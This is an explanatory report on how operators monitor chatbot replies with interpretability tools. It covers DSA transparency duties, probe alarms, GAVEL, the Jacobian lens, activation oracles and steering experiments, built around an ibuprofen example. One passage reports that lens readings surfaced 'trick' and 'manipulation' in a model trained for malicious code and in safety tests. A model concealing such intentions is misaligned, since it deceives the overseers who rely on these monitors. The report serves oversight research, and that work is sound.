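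*Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) explains that the Act requires a hosting service to send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content, payments, account or access to the service. The statement must always include the type of restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual rule, an explanation of how the content breaks that rule, and the ways to seek redress. Where relevant, it must also describe any use of automation. Software may write the statement. The Act makes exceptions for deceptive commercial spam, for certain orders from authorities and for users whose contact details the service doesn't have.

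Article 17 covers the rule, the facts and the means of appeal. It does not require a score, an error rate or the change that would have reversed the decision.

The article applies to a chatbot only if it is a hosting service. The Council of the EU's text of the law defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at the user's request. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because Husovec treats it as an open question whether search engines are hosting services. In *Between Search and Platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' inputs and the customised chatbots they create.

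The designation also leaves the status of ordinary chat unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that it rests on ChatGPT's search function, which many conversations don't use. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including to public health. These duties could give a regulator information about the monitor as a whole, but they don't entitle a user to an explanation of why a particular reply was blocked.

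Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 may not cover restrictions on its output. The article's opening words, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, limit the duty to restrictions imposed because information "provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026) observes that a chatbot's user provides only the prompt, while the AI generates the output.

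In the ibuprofen case, the user's message broke no rule and the monitor blocked text that the chatbot wrote, so Article 17 would probably not apply. It is even less likely to apply if the company shows the reply with a warning instead of blocking it, since Husovec thinks that labels alone generally fall outside the article. The argument that it applies is much stronger if a company suspends someone's account over her prompts or removes a customised chatbot that she made.

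For now, then, an operator who gives full reasons for blocking a reply will mostly be doing so by choice.

### Two explanations of the ibuprofen alarm

Here is an invented notice that many companies would be happy to send:

> Our AI flagged your conversation because ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, which could be dangerous given your medical history. The assistant's response didn't account for your condition, so we stepped in to protect you. We are 93% confident in this decision.

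The notice's medical point is correct, and most readers would find the notice reassuring, but it doesn't cite a rule or quote the conversation. It treats a score of 0.93 as a 93% probability. It also says the assistant "overlooked" the user's condition, but nothing about the alarm supports that claim about why the assistant wrote the reply. The notice doesn't tell the user what would have changed the decision or how to challenge it.

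The notice may also be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates why the monitor raised the alarm, even if all its medical statements are true. Suppose an engineer replaces "kidney disease" with "hay fever" and the score stays at 0.92. The monitor must then have reacted to something else, perhaps to any mention of a drug and a dose.

A notice that meets the requirements is longer and less soothing. The scores come from the example above, and the other figures are also invented:

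> We held back a reply that recommended ibuprofen for your back pain because our rules don't allow medical advice that conflicts with a condition you have told us about. Your first message included the words "I have chronic kidney disease", and doctors generally advise people with kidney disease against ibuprofen. An automatic monitor made this decision. It gave the reply a score of 0.93, and it holds back replies that score above 0.80. The score is not a probability. Pharmacists checked 200 recent decisions under this rule and agreed with 124 of them. In tests, the score fell to 0.08 when we replaced your mention of kidney disease with hay fever, and to 0.31 when we instead added advice to speak to a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. Removing other parts of the conversation made little difference. If we have misunderstood your condition or you disagree with the decision, you can select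 "Request a review". A pharmacist who can overrule the monitor will read the conversation and reply within one working day. If you need pain relief sooner, you can ask your local pharmacist. This notice explains why the monitor held back the reply, but we don't know why the chatbot recommended ibuprofen.

Some users will not read all of this, so a company could show the first paragraph and the review button and put the rest behind a link. The figure of 124 out of 200 may worry people, because pharmacists disagreed with 38% of the decisions, and a company might be tempted to leave it out. But users can see from it that an appeal has a realistic chance.

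The difference between the notices matters most when the alarm is false. If the user had written "My father has chronic kidney disease" and the monitor had attributed the condition to her, the first notice would only refer to "your medical history". She might conclude that the company knew something about her health that she didn't. The second notice would quote her words about her father, so she could see the mistake at once.

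## Explanation methods and which of them run live

The second notice quotes the user's own words and reports how edits changed the score. An operator needs software to find that evidence. If the software is fast enough, the user gets the explanation with the warning. Otherwise, she has to wait for it or do without.

### Highlighted tokens and named features

The simplest explanation colours each token by its probe score. This takes no extra work, because the monitor has already computed the scores. If the verdict is the average of a linear probe's token scores, the colours account for it exactly. Suppose four tokens have scores of 3, 1, −1 and 1. The average is 1, and the first token contributes 3/4 = 0.75 of it.

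The colours don't explain why a token scored high, because attention has mixed information from earlier tokens into its activations. In the ibuprofen case, the highlight might fall on the drug's name, and a reviewer would not know why an ordinary painkiller was flagged. To trace the score to the mention of kidney disease, the operator can edit the conversation and score it again. Each edit takes one prefill pass, and several can run in parallel, so this is practical for flagged replies.

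Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer more detail by listing the features that are active at the highlighted token. An SAE only numbers its features, so a person or a model has to name them. A labelling model usually gets the texts on which a feature is most active and describes what those texts have in common. In a typical example on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share such features, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the label "job titles" to feature 59,469, one of 131,072 in an SAE for the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

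The labelling happens once, in advance, so during a conversation the software only has to compute the features and look up their names. For the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder described earlier, this takes about 268 million operations per token (2 × 4,096 × 32,768). That is 1.7% of what the language model uses, so an operator could run it on every response.

The labels are the weak point because a model that writes them from only the strongest activations can miss other things a feature responds to, or gaps like the "living room" feature's poor performance in French. A tester can check a label by using it to predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. Some concepts may also have no feature. If no feature represents kidney disease, for example, an explanation built from features cannot mention it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders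 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps in coverage.

### GAVEL's rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) first names 23 "cognitive elements" and then trains detectors to match them. These elements are small things a model may be doing or discussing at a given token, such as making a threat, telling someone to click on something, or discussing tax. Nine rules combine them with "and" and "or" to describe kinds of misuse, including scams, racist content and the encouragement of delusions.

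For each element, the team took 300 short texts written by GPT-4.1, told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This gave a clearer signal than having the model read the text. They used the output of the attention steps, which let them detect 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 82.3% for the other step in each layer. They then trained a small neural network to estimate, for every token, the probability that each element was present.

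The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or opening dangerous links, is

create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for an email that looks like it comes from a bank. With perfect detectors, the rule would work like this:

| Latest words | Elements present so far | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear customer" | Create content | Not met |
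| "your account is locked" | Create content | Not met |
| "click the link below" | Create content, click/enter | Met |

The monitor raises an alarm at "click", and a reviewer can see the rule, the two elements and the tokens that activated them. She can also work out that removing the instruction to click would have reversed the verdict. If the email had also asked for a password, "provide/give" would still have satisfied the rule without "click".

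Because the rule is readable, a reviewer can also criticise it. It doesn't mention deception, so a newsletter that tells readers to click a link and register for a picnic would meet it too. The rule for elections requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", so many school essays would meet it. The paper's plain-language version of the phishing rule also contains a slip, saying "grant" where the formula uses "provide/give". In a live system, a slip like that would give users the wrong reason for an alarm.

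In most of the experiments, an element that appeared once counted as present for the rest of the conversation. A chatbot that wrote a poem in its first reply and told the user to click "Settings" twenty messages later would therefore meet the phishing rule. As with the maximum of token scores, longer conversations give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

For the main tests, GPT-4.1 wrote 100 conversations involving misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects in each category. With Mistral-7B as the monitored model, GAVEL detected 86% of tax scams, 90% of conversations that fed delusions and 95% of phishing. It flagged 0–2% of the harmless conversations in each category. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse instead of elements flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average, and 35% of those in the phishing category.

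The false alarm rate was much higher on some everyday conversations, at 8.8% on the UltraChat collection compared with 0.8% on DialogueSum. If one conversation in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1% of alarms at the 8.8% rate would be correct. The UltraChat result is probably a better guide to live use than the near-zero rates, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the main test conversations.

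Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4 as a judge. The two performed about equally on plain conversations. When the team diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for delusions and 15% for election interference, while GAVEL stayed above 85% in every category. The team credits this to monitoring internal states. Another reason may be that an element stays in GAVEL's memory once it has appeared, regardless of later chatter. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current judge might do much better.

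Mistral-7B needed 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to that, which comes to about 63 extra milliseconds over a 300-token reply. That delay is short enough that an operator could run GAVEL on every response.

To catch the ibuprofen mistake, she could add the elements "recommends ibuprofen" and "user has kidney disease" and require both. The alarm would then include the two passages a pharmacist needs. She would need similar pairs for many other drugs and conditions, and the "recommends ibuprofen" detector would need to avoid firing on replies that advise against the drug.

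### Words the model is ready to say

GAVEL can report only the elements its developers thought of, whereas the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, can report any token in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the lens to translate a list of activations into words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later in the text.

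To build the lens, they measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's final layer. Suppose raising one activation by 0.1 increases the score for "kidney" by 0.3 in a medical conversation and by 0.1 in a recipe. The slopes are 3 and 1, with an average of 2, so each unit of that activation adds 2 to the lens's score for "kidney". The researchers average such slopes over 1,000 texts to remove effects that are specific to one context. The resulting table of slopes, called a Jacobian, gives

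lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *h* is the list of activations and *J* is the table of average slopes. The function norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities form a short list that a person can read.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was at the top of the lens's list at several layers, although the sentence didn't mention fruit. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

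Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these words affect what the model says. They asked it to think of a sport, and when they replaced the "soccer" signal with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". Across many such swaps in 14 categories, the replacement was among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

They then split the model's full representation of each concept into two parts: the part in what they call the J-space, which contains everything that a small number of the lens's word signals can reproduce, and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

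The lens therefore detects signals that affect what the model reports, but it misses much of what the model uses. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense. The word "past" appeared in the lens when the model had to name the tense, but never when it only had to continue the passage, even though the continuation was in the right tense. So an auditor who doesn't find "kidney" in the lens cannot conclude that the model has lost track of the user's disease.

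A word's presence in the lens can also mislead. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear there more often than not mentioning it. If "poison" appears, the model may be following an instruction to avoid the topic.

The lens is more useful for suggesting where an investigator might look. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "leverage" and "manipulation" in some safety tests where the output did not state these thoughts. However, there is no error rate for using such words to trigger alarms.

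*J-Space*, a walkthrough on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, built lenses for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. The Kimi lens took about 592 hours of graphics processor time to build, although it used only 14 passages. The Qwen lens could not show the numbers 21 and 42, because Qwen splits each into two tokens and the basic lens handles only single tokens. For the same reason, a basic lens could not show "ibuprofen" in any model that splits the name.

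Once built, the lens takes fairly little computation to run. For a hypothetical model with 5,000 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, producing a full list takes about 1.55 billion operations per token at one layer. That would add 3% to the computation of a chatbot with 27 billion parameters. Reading 25 layers, as Gurnee and colleagues usually do, would add 72%. Scoring one chosen word at one layer takes only about 10,000 operations, as many as a linear probe. An operator could therefore track a few chosen words in every response and produce full lists only for flagged responses.

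### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list of words still needs interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so do SAEs and attribution graphs, which "don't speak for themselves". Some researchers therefore train language models to describe activations in sentences.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A reviewer could ask such an oracle whether the chatbot was taking the user's kidney disease into account. On model-auditing tests, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods.

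An oracle's answer may be fluent but wrong, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that its stated confidence can be almost unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The paper also describes reducing invented answers by sampling several and keeping only those that mostly agree. This multiplies the compute needed, and an oracle that consistently makes the same mistake would pass the check.

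Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for such answers with a pair of models. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. The measure of success is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean)

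If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and rebuilding from descriptions gives 0.15, the share of error removed is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The pairs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped Anthropic find a fault before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the method's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in another language.

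To test whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses, the researchers had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme about a carrot. The description mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the word. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The edit succeeded about half the time and produced some odd results.

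The descriptions also contain many invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the output of four describing models that Anthropic had released. They found that 76–93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. For a sentence that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

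The same descriptions carried useful information. A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. During training, the descriptions became both more informative and less reliable, because a false detail still earns a reward if it helps the second model rebuild the activations. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that keeps most of the descriptions' usefulness and slows the increase in false details.

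Their 76–93% doesn't measure how many claims about the model's internal state are false, because a claim can be true of that state without being supported by the text. The first line of the carrot rhyme doesn't mention a rabbit, so a check against the text would probably mark the planned word as unsupported, although the edit suggests the plan was real. But a reader can't easily tell such a claim from an invented name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes more than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens more than those that appear once.

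These descriptions take too long to generate for every token. If each is 150 tokens long, describing every token of a 300-token reply means writing 45,000 tokens with a model as large as the chatbot. At 50 tokens per second, a single description takes three seconds, which is acceptable for a flagged reply. A reviewer could use it as a lead, but an operator should not send it to the user. The woman with kidney disease might read that the chatbot took her for a man with diabetes, and she could not tell whether it had.

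### Tracing how a reply came about

An attribution graph comes closer than these methods to fully explaining why the chatbot recommended ibuprofen. To build one, software records which features were active while the model wrote a word, then works backwards from the word to estimate how much each feature contributed to it, directly or through other features. The result is a network of features connected by weighted links.

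The toy model from the discussion of decodable information shows why this helps. For a user without an ulcer, it recommends ibuprofen when 2*B* − 3*K* is above zero, where *B* stands for back pain and *K* for kidney disease. Suppose *K* should be 1 but has faded to 0.2 after twenty messages. Back pain contributes 2 and kidney disease −0.6, so the total is 1.4 and the model recommends ibuprofen. Restoring *K* to 1 would lower the total to −1, so the model would no longer recommend it.

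In a different faulty model, *K* might still be 1 but have a weight of only −0.6. The total would again be 1.4, and the reply would be the same. An engineer could see from the two graphs that the first model lost the information and the second gave it too little weight. The two faults would need different fixes.

In a real model, the contributions are approximations, and the features have the same labelling and coverage problems as before, so the engineer has to change the important features and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. She also has to prune the graph, read the labels and group related features. If 200 features are left after pruning and she spends a minute on each, she needs more than three hours to understand one word of one reply. The method is therefore too slow for live use, though it may be worth the effort for a serious, recurring fault.

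*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the first step by building graphs from the model's own neurons, the individual units inside each layer. This removes the need to train an SAE and avoids the errors an SAE makes when rebuilding activations. The paper finds that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, meaning a similarly small number can account for a behaviour. But a short list of neurons is useful to a person only if she can tell what each one does.

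### The dispute over single neurons

Many researchers turned to SAEs partly because they believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. On 15 October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata challenged this view in an essay. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative directions in which it can respond. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

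Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an older image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated these as a random mixture. He thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped outline, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He argues that neurons start with one pattern and branch out to related ones. For instance, a neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself".

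He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The definition of "one main meaning" is a larger source of uncertainty, and a looser standard could account for part of the increase.

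Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the example neurons still look mixed. The definition matters a great deal when explaining alarms. If a monitor reported that "do it yourself" was active when the neuron had only responded to the letters "iy", the explanation would be wrong even though the neuron counted as having a single meaning.

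Nanda also objects that neurons act in combination. Even if every neuron had a precise label, a harmless-looking neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks.

*The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what solving interpretability could make possible, including something close to a perfect brain scan of models in live use. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and he cautions that he may well be wrong. A technical paper is still to come. If he is right, live audits would benefit mainly from better labels, since reading neurons already takes very little computation. Operators would still need to measure how often alarms based on those labels were correct.

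### Showing readings to users

Most of these tools are for specialists, but the chatbot TalkTuner shows its users what it has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) reports an early user study of it. A panel beside the conversation displays the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. The user can correct an estimate, for example by setting gender to "male", and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

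Besides correcting mistakes, this control can give the user some evidence that the model uses the estimate, if the new answer differs. A display alone could not provide that evidence. A similar panel for medical facts might have warned the woman with kidney disease, before she asked about painkillers, that the chatbot no longer represented her condition. The panel would need its own accuracy tests, because a user who saw "kidney disease: 95%" might wrongly assume that every answer took her disease into account.

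Later displays show more but mostly serve researchers. GAVEL includes a tool that shows cognitive elements token by token, Gurnee and colleagues published an interactive viewer for the Jacobian lens, and Neuronpedia offers written descriptions of activations from open models. These tools give little evidence about whether ordinary users would make better decisions if they saw such readings.

### Which methods are fast enough

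An operator could combine these methods in a cascade. None of them provides an error rate or an appeals process, so the operator has to add both. The table sorts the methods by the resource requirements above, including the invented examples.

| When it can run | Method | What it produces | Time or computation | What it adds to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response | Token highlighting | Coloured words | None beyond the probe | The passage |
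| Every response | SAE features with labels | Named features | About 2% of the model's computation | Possible reasons, if the labels are right |
| Every response | GAVEL | A rule, its elements and their tokens | 0.21 ms per token | The rule, the passage and any context the elements cover |
| Every response | Jacobian lens, chosen words | A score for each word | About 10,000 operations per word, token and layer | Hints about context |
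| Every response | User dashboard | The chatbot's estimates about the user | Small, if probes supply the estimates | Context that the user can correct |
| Flagged responses | Editing and rescoring | The change in score | One prefill pass per edit | The decisive context and what would reverse the verdict |
| Flagged responses | Jacobian lens, full lists | Ranked words | About 1.6 billion operations per token and layer | Leads for a reviewer |
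| Flagged responses | Activation oracles and written descriptions | Sentences, often with invented details | Seconds per description | Leads for a reviewer |
| Offline study | Attribution graphs | A network of contributing features | Hours of manual work per word | Evidence about why the chatbot wrote the reply |
| Offline study | Labelling features or neurons | Names for later use | Once per model or SAE | Labels for the live methods |
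| Offline study | Building a Jacobian lens | A lens for one model | About 592 processor-hours for Kimi K3 | The lens for the live methods |

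## Acting on an alarm

When a monitor flags the ibuprofen reply, the operator can record the alarm and show the reply anyway, or hold the reply until a pharmacist has read it. The better choice depends largely on how often such alarms are correct and whether the monitor provides anything besides a score.

### Seven possible actions

The times in this table assume the chatbot from the earlier cost examples, which takes about 6.5 seconds to write 300 tokens.

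| Action | Time it needs | Cost of a false alarm | What the monitor has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | None for the user | Storage, and some loss of privacy if staff read the log | A score |
| Add a warning | Under a second, with prepared text | Needless worry | The general type of harm |
| Fetch sources | A few seconds | A short delay | The claim to check and its context |
| Regenerate the reply | About 6.5 seconds | A delay, and possibly a worse reply | What was wrong |
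| Stop the reply | Almost none | A lost answer | A reliable alarm during generation |
| Steer the model | Almost none per token | A good reply may turn bad | A change to the activations that fixes the fault |
| Refer to a person | Minutes to a working day | A long wait and a reviewer's time | The passages in question and a reason |

A log doesn't help the current user, but the operator needs one to find recurring faults. A warning can help even when the monitor has detected very little. "Check with a pharmacist before taking any medicine" would be good advice for the woman with kidney disease even if the monitor had detected only that the reply was about drugs. But people who see such a warning under every answer will probably stop reading it.

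The software can fetch useful sources only if it has the right search terms. If the alarm supplies only the reply's score of 0.93, the software might search for "ibuprofen back pain" and find pages that support the bad advice. It needs to search for ibuprofen and kidney disease together.

Blocking a reply is fast, but it can be dangerous when the alarm is false. If the monitor blocks a chatbot's reply telling a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, this could do more harm than most of the replies it rightly blocks would have done.

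Human reviewers can avoid many of these errors, but they are slow. In the earlier example with a 1% false positive rate, the monitor raised 10,890 alarms per million replies. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 545 hours, or 68 eight-hour days. Most operators would want a second monitor to filter the alarms first.

### Why a second attempt may not help

A model that gets the same conversation again may make the same mistake again. Say it recommends ibuprofen in 80% of its attempts, and the monitor catches 90% of those replies and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The operator regenerates the reply until one passes. On each attempt, the chance that a bad reply passes is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that a good one passes is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. The share of bad replies among those that users finally see is

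0.08 / (0.08 + 0.198) = 29%

If the operator stopped after the first attempt instead, 8% of users would see a bad reply, but 72% would get no reply. Each new attempt gives the model another chance to write a bad reply that the monitor misses. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's errors are independent between attempts, whereas a monitor that always misses this kind of mistake would pass the first reply.

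Telling the model what went wrong would help far more, for instance by adding "The user has chronic kidney disease" to the prompt. A language model that judged the transcript could write that note, but a probe gives only a score, so the operator would need one of the slower explanation methods to find out what to add.

### Comparing expected costs

The operator can compare actions by estimating what each costs when the flagged reply is unsafe and when it is safe. If *p* is the share of alarms that are correct, then

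expected cost = *p* × (cost if unsafe) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if safe)

The losses in this example are invented. Showing an unsafe reply has a loss of 100 units. Adding a warning reduces the loss only to 40, because some users will ignore the warning, and regenerating the reply with a note about the fault reduces it to 20. Stopping an unsafe reply still leaves a loss of 5, because the user's back hurts and she has no answer.

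| Action | Cost if unsafe | Cost if safe | *p* = 1% | *p* = 8% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 100 | 0 | **1.0** | 8.0 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| Warn | 40 | 1 | 1.4 | **4.1** | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Regenerate | 20 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.4 | **8.1** | 13.5 |
| Stop | 5 | 20 | 19.9 | 18.8 | 15.5 | **10.7** |

The best action, in bold, is different in each column. With these values, the operator should add a warning when more than 1.6% of alarms are correct, regenerate the reply above 9%, and stop it above 53%. A monitor whose alarms are correct 8% of the time would justify a warning but would be far below the threshold for stopping the reply. The pharmacists in the invented notice agreed with 62% of alarms, which would be enough to justify stopping it.

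The operator could warn at moderate scores and stop the reply at high ones, provided she has measured how often alarms are correct in each range. She should also weigh the consequences of each action separately for each kind of harm. If an unsafe reply did ten times as much damage and each action prevented the same share of it, stopping would become the least damaging action on average once about 10% of alarms were correct.

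The row for regenerating depends on the assumption that a new attempt removes 80% of the harm. An action that repairs fewer replies or spoils more good ones can easily be worse than a warning.

### Steering on 400 medical cases

Steering uses interpretability more directly than any other repair. If a probe can find a hazard in the model's activations, the operator might try to strengthen that signal until the model acts on it. Basu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 on the 400 medical cases described earlier.

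Two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Steerling-8B, were told to act as triage assistants, who decide whether a patient needs urgent care. Software counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B caught 51 (35%). In six of the cases, a kidney problem made a treatment unsuitable, as in the ibuprofen mistake. Steerling-8B caught one of these six.

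The researchers then tried four ways of changing the models' internal states:

- In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 named concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard to new values.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards.
- They took Qwen's average activations on the hazards it had caught, subtracted the average on those it had missed, and added a multiple of the difference at layer 22. They call this activation patching.
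- They added a difference of the same kind at layer 23, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

The table shows the best result reported for each method, with a random change for comparison where one is available.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, set to high values typical of caught hazards | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) | 26 corrected, 29 lost (random concepts switched off) |
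| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | – |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | – |

The separator vector did best, with a net gain of 15 hazards, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 1 it corrected five misses and lost five correct detections, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At strength 5 it had a net gain of 10, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the stronger effect probably isn't just disruption. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

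With the invented harm figures above, this steering method would be a poor response to an alarm. It would leave 76 of the 100 units of harm when the reply was unsafe, and it would cause 6 units when the reply was safe, because it spoils about 6% of good replies. A warning would result in less harm in both cases. Steering would be better than doing nothing only if more than about 20% of alarms were correct.

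#### Did the model know about the hazards?

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it. They calculate a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting Qwen's detection rate of 45.1% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These two figures aren't comparable, because a detection rate depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. A classifier with a perfect AUROC could still detect only 45% of hazards if its threshold were high enough.

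The paper's other figures allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 errors. If all 15 were missed hazards, it still caught 129 of 144, or 90%. Qwen's detection rate was too low because the software didn't recognise phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the rate rose to 73%. The gap is therefore at least 17 points, though much smaller than 53.

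This gap doesn't establish that Qwen represented the correct answer internally but failed to report it. The probe had learned from hundreds of labelled examples of this task, whereas Qwen had only an instruction. Much of the probe's success may also have come from vocabulary, since its AUROC was already 0.964 at the lowest layer tested, where activations mostly reflect individual words, and only 0.982 at the best layer.

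The probe could also have relied on the source of each case, the shortcut described earlier. Labeling every doctor-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would get 80% of the cases right. The probe did better than that, so it must have used something else, but style and alarming words together could explain much of its accuracy. Testing the probe on the doctor-written cases alone would show how much it depended on the source.

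#### How much the steering results prove

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, far too many for a person to read. Raising the chosen features had no effect on any output, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated. But replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction usually changes at least some replies, so a software fault could also explain this.

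The separator vector's result may be too favourable. The researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and picked the strength that worked best. They counted corrections and losses only among hazards. If steering simply made Qwen recommend urgent care more often, it would also have recommended it to some healthy people, and these figures would not include those errors.

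Two of the study's four methods, activation patching and the separator vector, differ mainly in the layer they change, so the study is also less broad than it first appears. The paper concludes that only the separator vector produced a net gain, but its results show a net gain of 11 for activation patching. Basu and colleagues sensibly suggest leaving the model alone and using the probe to send likely errors to a person instead.

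### Steering against made-up answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, had even less success with factual errors. They asked each of seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions. They then calculated the difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers, and added multiples of this difference to its activations just before it began to answer. They tried six multiples on each model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected a single wrong answer.

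One reason may be that the models hadn't learned the answers. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, got only 13% of the questions right. If a model has never learned who wrote a book, steering it towards truth in general can't supply the name. At best, steering might make the model answer "I don't know", which would still count as a failure on this test.

The attempt was also narrow, since Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one token position, and they say that wider interventions might work. Their probes were weak, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73, so the steering direction may have been only loosely related to truth. The exact zero is puzzling too. They got the same result when they added randomness to the models' word selection, which alone should occasionally produce a right answer. In the medical study, even random directions corrected a few errors.

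An operator who only wants to detect wrong answers might not need a probe. In the five models with 410 million parameters or more, a simple confidence measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, beat the probe. For Pythia-6.9B, the difference was 0.101 AUROC in the paper's results table and 0.157 in its abstract.

The probe's advantage is that it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. At that point its AUROC was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B. This is far too low to justify blocking answers, but it might be good enough for deciding when to fetch sources, because an unnecessary search does little harm. Roy and colleagues suggest this use, along with having the system decline to answer.

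### Where changing the reply has worked

Steering can change what a model writes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the internal signal for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby as the sport it was thinking of. The researchers knew which concept to remove and which to insert, and the model had learned both. Someone correcting a wrong answer to a trivia question doesn't know which concepts to swap and can't assume the model has learned the right one.

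The ibuprofen case is somewhere in between. The chatbot has probably learned that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease, so strengthening the signal for her condition might be enough. But the operator would first have to discover that kidney disease was the missing fact, and could then simply add it to the prompt, which is likely to work better. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and further training often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models.

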